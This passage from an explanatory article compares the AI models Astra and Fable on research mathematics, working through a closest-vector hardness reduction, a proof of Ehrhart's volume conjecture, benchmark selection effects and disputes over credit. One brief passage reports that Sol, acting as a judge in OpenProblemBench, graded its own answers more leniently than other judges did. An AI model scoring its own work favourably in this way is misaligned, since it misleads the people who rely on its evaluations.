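| $\omega$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\omega+1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each clause also gets tables of its own, one for every way of satisfying it. The clause "first or second" has three, for the values 01, 10 and 11. Here the table for 10 is a copy of the main table and the other two contain only zeros. A satisfying assignment therefore puts a single 1 in each row of the main table and of one table per clause, so with $\ell$ clauses and $|P|$ rows it uses

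$$R=(\ell+1)|P|$$

ones, or four in the toy version.

The bits are the unknowns, and they have to satisfy four kinds of equations:

- Every row of the main table contains an odd number of ones.
- The tables for each clause add up to the main table, with $1+1=0$.
- If one raises the marked values in each row to the power $j$ and adds them, the results follow a polynomial of low degree as the row changes. This holds for every $j$ up to a fixed limit.
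- In a clause's table, the same is true, with a lower degree, after one replaces each marked value $w$ in row $p$ by $(w-\beta)/(p-a)$. Here $a$ is a variable's anchor and $\beta$ is the value that the table prescribes for it. A correct table passes because $Q(X)-\beta$ is divisible by $X-a$ if $Q(a)=\beta$.

The powers look nonlinear, but they are known constants that multiply the unknown bits, so all the equations are linear.

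Astra then has to show that only satisfiable formulas allow solutions with few ones. Let $M$ be the total number of bits, and suppose that a solution has at most $4M^{1/200}R$ ones. Most rows then mark relatively few values, and the sums of those values' powers determine the values. Similarly, if two ordinary numbers add up to 5 and their squares add up to 13, they must be 2 and 3. Since the power sums follow polynomials from row to row, the marked values form branches of an algebraic curve.

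The main table has an odd number of branches, so it has at least one. Because the clause tables add up to the main table, that branch also appears in at least one table for each clause. Roughly speaking, the equations with the anchors then force the branch to approach the prescribed value at each of that clause's anchors. It can't approach both 0 and 1 at the same anchor, so clauses that share a variable give it the same value. Together, these values form an assignment that satisfies every clause.

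The last step constructs the lattice, which consists of all integer vectors that solve the equations modulo 2 when every right-hand side is replaced by 0. The target is any solution of the original equations. The squared distance from the target to the lattice equals the smallest number of ones in a solution. For example, if the only equation is $x_1+x_2+x_3=1$, the lattice consists of the integer triples with an even sum. The target $(1,1,1)$ is at distance 1 from the lattice point $(1,1,0)$, and their difference, $(0,0,1)$, is a solution with a single 1. Because the distance is the square root of the number of ones, the factor $M^{1/200}$ becomes $M^{1/400}$, which equals $n^{1/400}$ because the lattice has dimension $n=M$.

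The exponent is so small because Astra's reduction uses an enormous field. If $N$ is the size of the formula plus 100, the field has at least $N^{200}$ elements and the lattice has more than $N^{400}$ dimensions. Even the shortest formula produces a lattice with over $10^{800}$ dimensions, for which the factor $n^{1/400}$ is about 100. Nobody could run the reduction, though it still counts as fast in theory because these sizes are fixed powers of $N$.

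According to *How the Ideas Came Together*, the main obstacle was that positive and negative contributions could cancel and hide a violated clause. Astra first used signed counts over a large prime field, with four coordinates for each position. That approach also leads to a complete proof, but the version with bits is simpler.

### Later improvements

The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert discussed the proof in August on Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026). He said he would have guessed beforehand that the theorem was probably false. He called the step from 3SAT to the bit equations "just unlike anything I've ever seen". He asked specialists in coding problems, and they hadn't seen anything like it either. The ingredients were familiar, but he said it was the first AI result in his field he could confidently call "really original".

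He also wondered why Astra had stopped at 1/400. He said an AI model can raise the exponent to 1/28 just by choosing better numbers in the same proof. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026), a preprint submitted on 11 August, proved hardness for every exponent below 1/8. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) extended this to every exponent below 1/2, which is as far as such results can go if the usual beliefs about NP are right. Peikert credited that last step to a Twitter user called Mira, who got it by prompting AI models for a few days.

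### What it means for cryptography

Several new encryption and signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems. Astra's theorem neither breaks these schemes nor proves them secure; Peikert says that "crypto is not in this regime at all".

The factors are too small for cryptography. Peikert mentioned $n$, $n^{1.5}$ and $n^2$ as typical factors for the related problems on which cryptographers can base their schemes. In 1,000 dimensions, the smallest of these is 1,000, while Astra's factor is 1.017. Even Song's improved factor stays below $\sqrt n\approx32$. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, so most instances could still be easy, whereas a cryptographic scheme needs randomly drawn keys to be hard to break almost every time.

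Peikert still found the result mildly reassuring. The fast algorithms known for these problems guarantee only factors that grow almost like $2^n$, which leaves a huge gap between the factors proved hard and those anyone can achieve quickly. Cryptography uses factors near the hard end of that gap. The theorem is not directly connected to Anthropic's July attack on the signature scheme HAWK, which, according to The Hacker News (2026), cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$.

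### Fable's missing proof

No paper by Fable on this problem has turned up, so its exponent, assumptions and approach are unknown. Alpöge says Fable's argument differed from Astra's. That is plausible, since Astra's own work with signed counts shows that there is more than one approach.

The first thing to check in such a paper would be whether it assumes the Projection Games Conjecture, because a proof that did would only repeat what Moshkovitz and Mukhopadhyay had done. A proof without that assumption, using an approach of Fable's own, would be better evidence of originality than *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, which adds one new step to a known method. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, describes the result as "polynomial-factor hardness of approximation" and gives no exponent, so any fixed power would have been enough if Alpöge's problem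 statement was equally brief.

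## Problem 8: Ehrhart's volume conjecture, where both models found the same argument

Problem 8 also involves a lattice, but only the simplest one, the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. In 1964 the French mathematician Eugène Ehrhart considered convex bodies, which are solid shapes without dents or holes. He conjectured that if the centroid (center of mass) of an $n$-dimensional convex body $K$ is a lattice point, and the interior of $K$ contains no other lattice point, then

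$$\operatorname{vol}(K)\le\frac{(n+1)^n}{n!}.$$

In the plane the limit is 9/2, and the triangle with corners $(-1,-1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ reaches it. Its two short sides have length 3, so its area is 9/2, and the average of its corners is $(0,0)$. A point $(x,y)$ is in the interior if $x>-1$, $y>-1$ and $x+y<1$. If $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers, neither can be negative and their sum can't be positive, which leaves only the origin.

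Without the condition on the centroid, the volume could be arbitrarily large. For example, the triangle with corners $(0,-0.01)$, $(-101,1)$ and $(101,1)$ has an area of about 102, and the origin is its only interior lattice point. But its centroid is at about $(0,\,0.66)$.

### What mathematicians had proved

Ehrhart proved the conjecture for the plane in 1955, before he stated the general version. In 1979 he proved it for simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. For arbitrary bodies, Hermann Minkowski's theorem on symmetric bodies leads to a limit of $4^n$. In ten dimensions that is about a million, while Ehrhart's conjectured limit is about 7,148. Later work lowered $4^n$ by an exponential factor but didn't reach the conjectured value.

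One special case has a very short proof, which OpenAI credits to Bo'az Klartag. Suppose a plane body has its centroid at the origin and lies in the region $x\ge-1$, $y\ge-1$. Branko Grünbaum proved that any line through the centroid leaves at least 4/9 of the area on each side. The part of the body below the line $x+y=0$ fits in a triangle of area 2, so the total area is at most $\tfrac94\cdot2=\tfrac92$. The same argument works in $n$ dimensions if $n$ flat walls of this kind enclose the body.

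Many bodies don't have such walls. Benjamin Nill and Andreas Paffenholz gave one example, the parallelogram with corners $\pm(\tfrac32,\tfrac14)$ and $\pm(\tfrac32,\tfrac54)$. The only suitable walls are the lines $x-2y=1$ and $x-2y=-1$, which are parallel, so they don't form a corner. Ehrhart's theorem covers this example because the parallelogram is two-dimensional, but no theorem covered all such bodies in higher dimensions.

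Other progress came from complex geometry. A toric variety is a geometric space built from a polytope, a body with flat faces. Some toric varieties have a Kähler–Einstein metric, a particularly even way of measuring distances, and for an important class this happens exactly when the polytope's centroid is at the origin. *Examples of non-symmetric Kähler-Einstein toric Fano manifolds* (2009) described a consequence of Ehrhart's conjecture for these spaces and confirmed it for one family of polytopes up to dimension eight. *The projective space has maximal volume among all toric Kähler-Einstein manifolds* (2011) proved this consequence, and therefore the conjecture for the corresponding polytopes. In *The volume of Kähler-Einstein Fano varieties and convex bodies* (2012), Robert Berman and Bo Berndtsson extended the result to toric varieties with singular points.

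### The proof

Astra's proof and *The volume inequality in Ehrhart's conjecture*, the paper that probably came from the Fable runs, both turn the problem into one about complex functions. Place the centroid of $K$ at the origin, let $V$ be the volume of $K$, and let $\tau=(n!\,V)^{1/n}$. The conjecture is then that $\tau\le n+1$.

#### From a body to a function

Both proofs replace the body with a smooth convex function $\varphi$, its potential, that satisfies

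$$\det D^2\varphi=e^{-\varphi}.$$

Here $D^2\varphi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\varphi$, and the gradients of $\varphi$ fill the interior of $K$. Such a function exists exactly when the centroid is at the origin, so this step uses the condition on the centroid. For the one-dimensional body $[-1,1]$, the potential is $\varphi(x)=2\log\cosh(x/2)+\log2$. Its slope, $\tanh(x/2)$, takes every value between −1 and 1.

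The next step introduces $n$ nonzero complex numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and sets $x_i=\log|z_i|^2$. Each lattice point $m$ corresponds to the monomial $z^m=z_1^{m_1}\cdots z_n^{m_n}$, whose exponents may be negative. If one measures the size of a function $f$ by integrating $|f|^2e^{-\varphi}$, the monomial $z^m$ has finite size exactly when $m$ is in the interior of $K$.

For $[-1,1]$, the size of $z^m$ is, up to a constant,

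$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{mx}}{2\cosh^2(x/2)}\,dx.$$

The denominator grows like $e^{|x|}$, so the integral is finite only if $m$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The only such whole number is 0, and $z^0$ is the constant 1. In general, because $K$ has no other interior lattice point, only constant functions have finite size.

#### Squeezing a slope

Astra also uses the weights $e^{-k\varphi}$ for increasingly large whole numbers $k$. The monomials of finite size then correspond to the lattice points inside $kK$, the body scaled up by a factor of $k$, and there are about $Vk^n$ of them. Astra combines these monomials into functions that vanish to different orders at the point $p=(1,\dots,1)$. A function vanishes to order $q$ if it shrinks like the $q$-th power of the distance to $p$.

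Astra then multiplies the square of each function by $e^{tq}$, with $q$ capped at about $\tau k$, and adds up the results. As $k$ grows, the logarithms of these sums, divided by $k$, lead to a family of functions $\psi_t$ that starts at $\psi_0=\varphi$. The rest of the proof is about

$$L(t)=-\log\left(\frac1V\int e^{-\psi_t}\right),$$

which is 0 at $t=0$. Its starting slope $L'(0)$ is the average rate at which $\psi_t$ begins to rise. Both papers show, in slightly different notation, that

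$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\tau\;\le\;L'(0)\;\le\;n.$$

Comparing the two ends gives $\tau\le n+1$, which is the conjecture. A plane body of area 8, for example, would have $\tau=4$, so the slope would have to be at least 8/3 and at most 2, which is impossible.

The upper limit comes from a ball around $p$ with radius about $e^{-t/2}$. In this ball, the square of a function that vanishes to order $q$ is at most about $e^{-tq}$, which cancels the factor $e^{tq}$, so $\psi_t$ stays bounded. The ball has $2n$ real dimensions, two for each complex coordinate, so its volume is proportional to $e^{-nt}$. The integral can't shrink faster than that, so $L(t)$ is at most $nt$ plus a constant. If $L$ is convex, its slope never decreases, so the starting slope is at most $n$.

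Proving that $L$ is convex is the delicate part, because $L$ can fail to be convex even if $\psi_t$ rises convexly with $t$ at every point. For example, if $\psi_t$ were 0 on one half of a space and $2t$ on the other, then $L(t)=-\log\frac{1+e^{-2t}}2$, which is not convex because it starts with slope 1 and levels off at $\log2$. According to *How the Ideas Came Together*, Astra spent a long time trying to rule this out by controlling a variance before it found another way.

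The solution is a theorem Berndtsson published in 2006 about the Bergman kernel, the largest value $|f|^2$ can have at a given point among functions of size 1. For families like $\psi_t$, the theorem implies that the logarithm of the kernel is convex in $t$ if the kernel doesn't vary from point to point. Here only constants have finite size, so the kernel is $1/\int e^{-\psi_t}$ everywhere, and its logarithm is $L$ minus a constant. With a second interior lattice point, other functions would also have finite size and this argument would fail.

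#### Where the papers differ

For the lower limit, Astra counts. A function vanishes to order $j$ if all its Taylor coefficients of degree less than $j$ are zero, which is about $j^n/n!$ conditions. Since there are about $Vk^n$ independent functions, many of them must vanish to a high order. Divided by $k$, the average order is in the limit at least

$$\frac1V\int_0^\tau\left(V-\frac{s^n}{n!}\right)ds=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\tau.$$

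The interval $[-1,1]$ is a direct example. The $2k-1$ monomials from $z^{-(k-1)}$ to $z^{k-1}$ span the same space as the functions $z^{-(k-1)}(z-1)^j$, with $j$ running from 0 to $2k-2$. The average order of these functions is $k-1$, and $(k-1)/k$ tends to 1 as $k$ grows. The upper limit is also 1 because an interval of length 2 reaches Ehrhart's bound.

Instead of introducing $k$ and counting, the Anthropic paper takes, for each number $\lambda$, the largest plurisubharmonic function that stays below $\varphi$ and falls to $-\infty$ at $p$ at least as fast as $\lambda\log|z-p|^2$. Plurisubharmonic functions are the complex counterpart of convex ones. The paper proves that this function equals $\varphi$ except on a region of mass at most $\lambda^n/n!$. Integrating over $\lambda$ from 0 to $\tau$ gives the same integral as Astra's. The mass estimate takes about four of the paper's 15 pages,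 whereas Astra's counting lemma has a two-line proof, but Astra needs extra work to show that its finite sums converge.

So Alpöge's description, "basically the exact same argument", is fair. Both proofs use the same potential, the same point $p$, Berndtsson's theorem, the same shrinking ball and the same final inequality. The families of functions also correspond once one adds $\tau t$ to the Anthropic paper's version. Only the calculation of the lower limit is really different.

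Neither proof determines which bodies reach the limit. Ehrhart's conjecture also predicts that a change of coordinates that preserves the lattice can turn any such body into the simplex that generalizes the triangle above. Weisstein's *Ehrhart Volume Conjecture* still lists that part as open, but *The Zaks-Perles-Wills volume conjecture I* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) credits a separate paper by Liu with proving it.

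### Why the models agreed

A leak is the most worrying explanation. OpenAI's chapter on the conjecture begins with a one-page outline of the proof, and a model that had seen only this outline might well have written a paper with the same structure and different details. Comparing the two papers therefore can't rule out a leak.

It does make a leak less likely, though. The outline mentions the counting argument, so a model that had read it would have had little reason to replace a two-line lemma with four pages of difficult analysis. The papers on Anthropic's server about Connes's conjecture and quantum games also use very different methods from Astra's. If Fable had had access to OpenAI's document, it would be odd for it to have used the document only for Ehrhart's conjecture. Alpöge took precautions to prevent this kind of leak, and he pointed out the similarity himself.

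The existing literature explains the agreement better. Both papers cite the same three sources on the potential and the Bergman kernel. OpenAI's paper also cites two close precedents for the whole proof. Berman and Berndtsson had combined a convexity argument with a function that goes to $-\infty$ at a single point. In 2018, Kento Fujita used the same count of vanishing conditions, with the same integral, to prove a volume bound in a related field. The Anthropic paper cites neither, but it calls its counterpart to $L$ a "Ding-type functional", a term from the study of Kähler–Einstein metrics. Its author evidently knew that field, and both models probably encountered this work in training.

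There may also be few other ways to prove the theorem. Before turning to complex geometry, Astra tried to build a symmetric body out of $K$ and apply Minkowski's theorem. That worked perfectly for the simplex that reaches the limit, but for other bodies it required an inequality that Astra couldn't prove. Another elementary approach gave only a bound of $(n+1)^n$, about 26 billion in ten dimensions, without the division by $n!$. Counting vanishing conditions supplies the missing $n!$ automatically.

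Even then, Astra's first version worked only for polytopes whose corners have rational coordinates. *How the Ideas Came Together* says the "real breakthrough" was noticing that the potential exists for any body with the right centroid, so the argument doesn't need a polytope. The theorem behind this observation dates from 2013. So specialists had all the main tools by 2018, but apparently nobody had combined them for arbitrary bodies.

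Most likely, both models knew the same literature, and it pointed strongly toward one proof. The two proofs of the formula bound in problem 5 also resemble each other and build on closely related earlier work. If Fable's logs contained failed attempts like Astra's and showed Fable gradually arriving at the potential and the point $p$, a leak would be very hard to believe.

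## What five out of ten shows about the two models

The published evidence is much stronger for some of Alpöge's five problems than for others. This table is based on the assumption that the four papers on Anthropic's server are Fable's work.

| Problem | Question | What Fable's paper proves | Fable's argument next to Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Connes's conjecture | Is it true? | No | Different |
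| 5. Permanent | Is there a better lower bound? | Yes for formulas, nothing for circuits | Nearly the same for formulas |
| 6. Quantum games | Is the decay exponential? | Yes, at a much lower guaranteed rate | Different |
| 7. Closest vector | Is it hard for larger factors? | No paper found | Different, by Alpöge's account |
| 8. Ehrhart's conjecture | Is the volume limit right? | Yes | The same apart from one calculation |

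Problems 4, 6 and 8 have yes-or-no answers, and Fable's papers settle all three. The goal in problems 5 and 7 is a better bound, so success is a matter of degree, and Alpöge didn't say which bounds Fable reached. A strict count from the papers is three results out of ten, plus half of a fourth result.

Unlike Astra's proofs, Fable's have no Lean certificates, and no specialist appears to have published a review of them. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* and *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* each contain a mistaken side remark. The mistakes don't affect the main theorems, but they suggest that nobody checked the papers closely before they went online.

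Whether Fable's and Astra's arguments match is weaker evidence about the models than it might seem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind Epoch AI's benchmark, describes cases where Astra solved the same problem several times. Its six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and so did its four proofs of another. Its two disproofs of a third were essentially the same. If a single model varies this much between runs, Fable and Astra could easily produce different proofs without having different abilities. A close match on one or two problems out of five isn't surprising either.

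### The missing control group

Gary Marcus responded to Alpöge's thread by writing that "OpenAI didn't even have a control group". A control group here would be older models working on the same problems with the same budget. Without one, ten proofs from a new model could mean either that it can do things older models can't or that nobody had asked a model to solve these problems before. Fable's results suggest that the second explanation applies to at least some of the problems.

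In his newsletter, Marcus wondered whether OpenAI's real advance was finding which open problems suited "a certain kind of search and verify technique". The decisive idea may have been to look for such problems at all, and it probably came from a person. Once someone had identified the right problems, many systems might be able to solve them. He concluded that Astra's advance over other recent models might be "merely incremental". He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or GPT-5.7. He thought the choice would be easy for a company that believed it had made a huge leap, but this is weak evidence because product names are mostly marketing.

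His complaint that OpenAI hasn't said how many problems it tried is stronger. Noam Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, adding, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)". He also said that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem, so some of the failed attempts might succeed with a larger budget. Astra may also have solved more than ten problems, because OpenAI calls the results "a selection of ten".

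The mathematician Terence Tao raised the same problem in a July lecture, before Astra's results came out. As Adamczewski and Bloom summarize it, companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose their costs or how much people helped. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Alpöge made a rough start on this, but he didn't disclose Fable's costs or number of attempts either.

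Elliot Glazer, lead author on the original FrontierMath paper, said Alpöge's result fitted his suspicion that "Astra isn't a step change beyond Sol". He thought Sol could have produced some of the ten results, which he described as "a concerted elicitation effort", meaning OpenAI had worked hard to get the most out of the model. In his view, the real step changes in autonomous mathematics were Sol and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

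Alpöge didn't test Sol, so the runs support Glazer only if Sol is about as good as Fable. Zhou's counterexample to Connes's conjecture is more direct evidence, because Sol found most of the construction before OpenAI announced Astra's. But a mathematician guided Sol, and the counterexample covers only one of the ten problems.

### Why the score doesn't rank the models

Suppose Astra and Fable each try the same 100 open problems. Each solves ten, and five of those are the same.

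| | Fable solves it | Fable fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Astra solves it** | 5 | 5 |
| **Astra fails** | 5 | 85 |

Two equally good models could produce this result, because OpenAI's list contains only problems that Astra solved. That selection guarantees Astra ten out of ten, while Fable solved five. If Anthropic had published first, with a list of ten problems that Fable had solved, Fable would have had the perfect score and Astra might have solved five.

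In the same example, Astra solves ten problems and Fable solves five of those ten. If Fable also solves $x$ of the 90 problems where Astra fails, it solves $5+x$ in total, and $x$ can be anything from 0 to 90. Fable could therefore solve half as many problems as Astra or more than nine times as many, and still score five out of ten on Astra's list. To find $x$, someone would have to run Fable on the problems Astra failed, and OpenAI hasn't said what they are.

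Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in *OpenProblemBench*. They gave seven models 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per problem and no internet. Four AI models judged the answers and, on average, credited Astra with solving 14.0 percent of the problems and Sol with 7.0 percent.

Two of the judges each credited Astra with nine solutions. Every judge found between 13 and 16 problems that at least one model had solved, so by these two judges' counts, other models solved at least four problems that Astra didn't. But a third judge, Sol, credited Astra with 15 solutions, which leaves at most one problem that only other models solved. Sol also graded its own answers more leniently than the other three judges did. The judges had no answer key, and Li and colleagues didn't test Fable, so the figures only illustrate how one model's successes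 can leave out problems that other models solved.

A list of successes also contains some lucky ones. Of the five Erdős problems that Astra solved for Epoch AI, it solved two in every attempt, one in two of four attempts, and two in one of three. With one new attempt at each, one would expect it to solve

$$1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac13\approx3.2$$

of the five. Even this is probably too high, because a problem had to be solved at least once to get on the list, and the budgets varied between attempts. If OpenAI's ten results were similar, Astra itself might solve only six or seven of them in a single new attempt at each. Fable's five would then look much closer to Astra's performance than "five out of ten" suggests, unless Alpöge gave Fable many attempts.

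### What it is worth to know that a problem is solvable

Fable also had an advantage because Alpöge knew that all ten problems were within reach of an AI model. The official run of Epoch AI's benchmark suggests how much money such knowledge can save. Astra had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per attempt. It solved two, for $218 and $247, and the whole run cost roughly $20,000. Someone who knew which two to try could have got both proofs with the same model for $465, about 2% of that total.

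Knowing that a problem has been solved also affects how long people persist. When a model fails for a day on an open problem, people naturally conclude that the problem is too hard, but another attempt seems worthwhile if they know that another model has just solved it. Models may also give up too early. An X user called 1a3orn showed Fable the list of OpenAI's solved problems and asked what process had produced it. Fable's top guess was that the list came from a fictional scenario about superhuman AI mathematics. Dean W. Ball, a commentator on AI policy, suspected that models underestimate their abilities because they learned from text about the much weaker systems of 2023 and 2024.

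Knowing whether a conjecture is true or false is less valuable. A model that would otherwise split its effort equally between a proof and a disproof can at most double its effort on the right one. The gain was probably smaller for problems 6 and 8, because a model would naturally try to prove them first. The hint would have been most useful on problem 7, where even Peikert would have guessed wrong. Outsiders can't tell which of these hints Fable received without seeing Alpöge's problem statements. Epoch AI's benchmark avoids the issue by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

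### Does Fable's success make Astra less impressive?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz kept his estimate of Astra the same, because it had still found the ten proofs, but raised his estimates of Fable and Sol. He accepted that this made the gap between the models less certain, and thought outsiders didn't yet have enough information to say whether Astra was a step change. He also agreed with Marcus that OpenAI should have given Sol the same problems with a similar budget, though he understood why a company would skip a test that might hurt its marketing.

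Mowshowitz compared Astra's ability in mathematics to Claude Mythos's in cybersecurity. Other models can often find a software flaw if someone points them to the right lines of code, but Mythos can search a whole program and combine several flaws into an attack. He thinks Astra can similarly be given many major open problems and will solve some of them. He also thinks OpenAI deserves credit for being the first to try this and publish the results.

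The comparison gives Fable too little credit. Showing a model the faulty lines of code does much of its work for it, and the mathematical equivalent would be telling it the key lemma. By Alpöge's account, nobody gave Fable that kind of help. It had a statement of the problem, as Astra must have had, and perhaps a hint about the answer. If the hard part was choosing the right problems, OpenAI's staff may deserve the credit, since OpenAI hasn't said that Astra chose them.

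Fable's result is also a reason to revise the estimate of Astra. People had used the ten results to predict what Astra might solve next, and they judged the problems' difficulty largely by how long they had been open. If a second model can solve one of them in a day, that model is probably better than people thought, but the problem was probably also easier than its age suggested, which makes it weaker evidence that Astra can solve other hard problems. Robert made this argument on Aaronson's blog about the circuit bound in problem 5.

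### How large is the overhang?

If older models can solve the problems as soon as someone asks, there is an overhang like the one Sholto Douglas described in May. Mowshowitz concluded from the Fable runs that there is one. The Jacobian counterexample and Zhou's work with Sol also fit this conclusion, since both came before OpenAI's announcement.

The overhang doesn't seem to extend far into the most famous problems. Epoch AI gave the 68 Erdős problems to Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1, Sol and GPT-5.5, with the same $300 budget as Astra. None of the four solved any. If the 272 attempts had been independent, a success rate much above 1 percent would probably have produced at least one solution. They weren't fully independent, since the models faced the same problems, but the result is still poor for models that supposedly had many such proofs within reach.

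The test was hard in ways that Alpöge's may not have been. Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and interest, and a solution counted only if the model also wrote a complete Lean proof, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail. The budget also affected the results. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a release of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. So a failed attempt at $300 doesn't show that a problem is out of reach for AI, though OpenAI's release doesn't show that Fable or Sol could have found those proofs.

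### How far ahead Astra was

Epoch AI's test is the best available comparison of Astra, Fable and Sol under equal conditions, even though it used other problems. Astra solved two and the other models solved none. That is a small difference, but Astra also solved the same two problems in all its other attempts, so it wasn't just lucky. Fable and Sol might still have solved them with more attempts. The choice of problems, if anything, worked against Astra, because all 68 were still open in August, which excluded the Erdős problems that Astra had already solved.

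General benchmarks show a smaller lead for Astra, or none. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* scored Astra at 166 on an index of overall capability, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Willison (2026) reported on the day of the release that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Astra level with Sol on its general index and five points behind Fable 5.1. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted on OpenAI's release page, called Astra "a meaningful step change", referring specifically to how it learns to handle unfamiliar environments.

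Marcus was right that OpenAI's announcement couldn't show how much better Astra was than earlier models. His guess that the advance was incremental holds up fairly well for general ability but less well for research mathematics, where Astra was the only one of five models to solve anything in one test and had twice Sol's success rate in another. Glazer's claim is harder to judge because there is no agreed size for a "step change", though many people would count doubling the success rate on open problems as one.

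### The five problems that Alpöge didn't list

Alpöge's list leaves out sphere packing (1), codes (2), non-sofic groups (3), Ramsey numbers (9), and compactness and degeneracy (10). He wrote "so far" and may not have tried Fable on all of them. His five successes are consecutive, problems 4 through 8. Only 6 of the 252 ways to pick five problems from ten, about 2 percent, give a consecutive run. He may have worked through OpenAI's list in blocks. The run could also reflect Fable's abilities, because OpenAI put related problems next to each other and a model that is weak in one area would tend to fail on neighboring problems.

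Mowshowitz later reported that Fable and Sol had both proved, in their ordinary chat interfaces, that non-sofic groups exist. If so, Fable's total rises to six and includes the most famous of the ten results. But this is weaker evidence than a run under Alpöge's conditions, because OpenAI's construction was already online, chat products can often search the web, and a user who has read about the result can easily reveal part of it in the prompt.

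The other omissions may be better evidence of how the models differ. Adamczewski and Bloom name three AI solutions to Erdős problems as the most notable: the unit-distance conjecture from May and problems 146 and 183. All three problems were famous in their fields and had been studied in many papers. Problem 183 is OpenAI's result 9, and problem 146 is part of result 10. Fable isn't known to have solved either, and it also scored zero on the Erdős benchmark. Perhaps Astra's lead was largest on combinatorial problems that many people had already worked on, but nobody can confirm this without knowing whether Alpöge tried these problems.

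### The dispute over credit

OpenAI's first announcement claimed that there had been no progress "on the main result" for any of the ten problems in ten years or more. News outlets repeated the claim, with The Decoder writing that mathematicians had made no progress on any of the problems for at least ten years, "and much longer in most cases". Within days, mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas that were not properly credited.

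Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others" and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge objected that the announcement of the non-sofic group was exaggerated. He and some colleagues found that Astra's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a coauthor of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in their paper, and he blamed the exaggeration on the company's "big PR machine".

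OpenAI told the magazine that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper that week. It also revised its announcement, which no longer mentions a decade and calls the problems only "long-standing".

The original sentence was misleading, even on a generous reading. Most readers would take "on the main result" to mean that the field had been stuck, and Fournier-Facio argues that the two earlier papers show it wasn't. The phrase could also mean that nobody had yet found a non-sofic group, which was true. Miller's charge that OpenAI acted deliberately is harder to support, because a language model can reuse an idea from its training data without any record of where it came from. But people at OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts, so it was their job to look for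 the sources.

#### Do the earlier papers explain why several models succeeded?

Earlier papers explain part of the result. If the main ideas for a proof are already in print, any model that has learned from those papers may be able to combine those ideas. This fits the formula bound in problem 5 and Ehrhart's conjecture, where Astra and Fable drew on the same literature and found similar proofs. It also fits problem 6, where both built on Henry Yuen's work but used different parts of it.

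But the explanation doesn't predict which problems Fable would solve. The complaints in Scientific American concern results 1 and 3, which aren't on Alpöge's list. Problem 7 is on the list, even though Peikert and the specialists he consulted had never seen anything like Astra's central step. Published ingredients evidently aren't enough, and mathematicians had access to them for years too. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that new combinations of known techniques can be legitimate research, and that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

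### The comparison nobody has published

No controlled comparison of several models on OpenAI's ten problems appears to exist. Researchers could still run one, because models whose training data ends before August 2026 can't have learned the proofs in training. When Epoch AI updated its benchmark page on 29 October, the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026.

A fair test would ask Astra, Sol and Fable to prove or disprove the same neutrally worded statements without internet access. Each model would get several attempts, and the organizers would report all the failures. They would also have to decide what counts as an equal budget. Astra's release price was about twice Sol's, so the tokens that OpenAI valued at $2,000 would cost nearly $4,000 at Astra's rates. For the same money, Sol could write about twice as much as Astra.

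If Sol solved most of the ten problems, Glazer's view would look right. If it solved one or two while Astra repeated most of its successes, Astra's lead would be hard to dispute. To rank Astra against Fable, the organizers would also need problems that OpenAI hadn't picked from Astra's successes, ideally including the ones Astra failed to solve.

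## How the exchange was read as a race between companies

On 1 August, before Alpöge had replied, Willison (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as taking turns. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced its attack on the signature scheme HAWK, which took $100,000 worth of tokens. "Now it's OpenAI's turn to flex," Willison wrote. The X user Ananjan Nandi joked that it had all started with "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final", referring to Alpöge's work on the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July.

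OpenAI did not present the ten results as a reply to Anthropic. It said that it tries its models on open problems during development, and that its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May came from such a test. The disproof came two months before the Jacobian result, so OpenAI would probably have had mathematical results to announce that summer whatever Anthropic did.

### How commentators read the reply

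Gary Marcus thought the reply showed that Astra had never had much of a lead. On X he called it "hysterical news" and told people that OpenAI's publicity department had fooled them. But solving five of the ten problems in a day would still leave Astra ahead, and nobody has reported that Fable solved the sphere-packing, coding or graph problems on the list.

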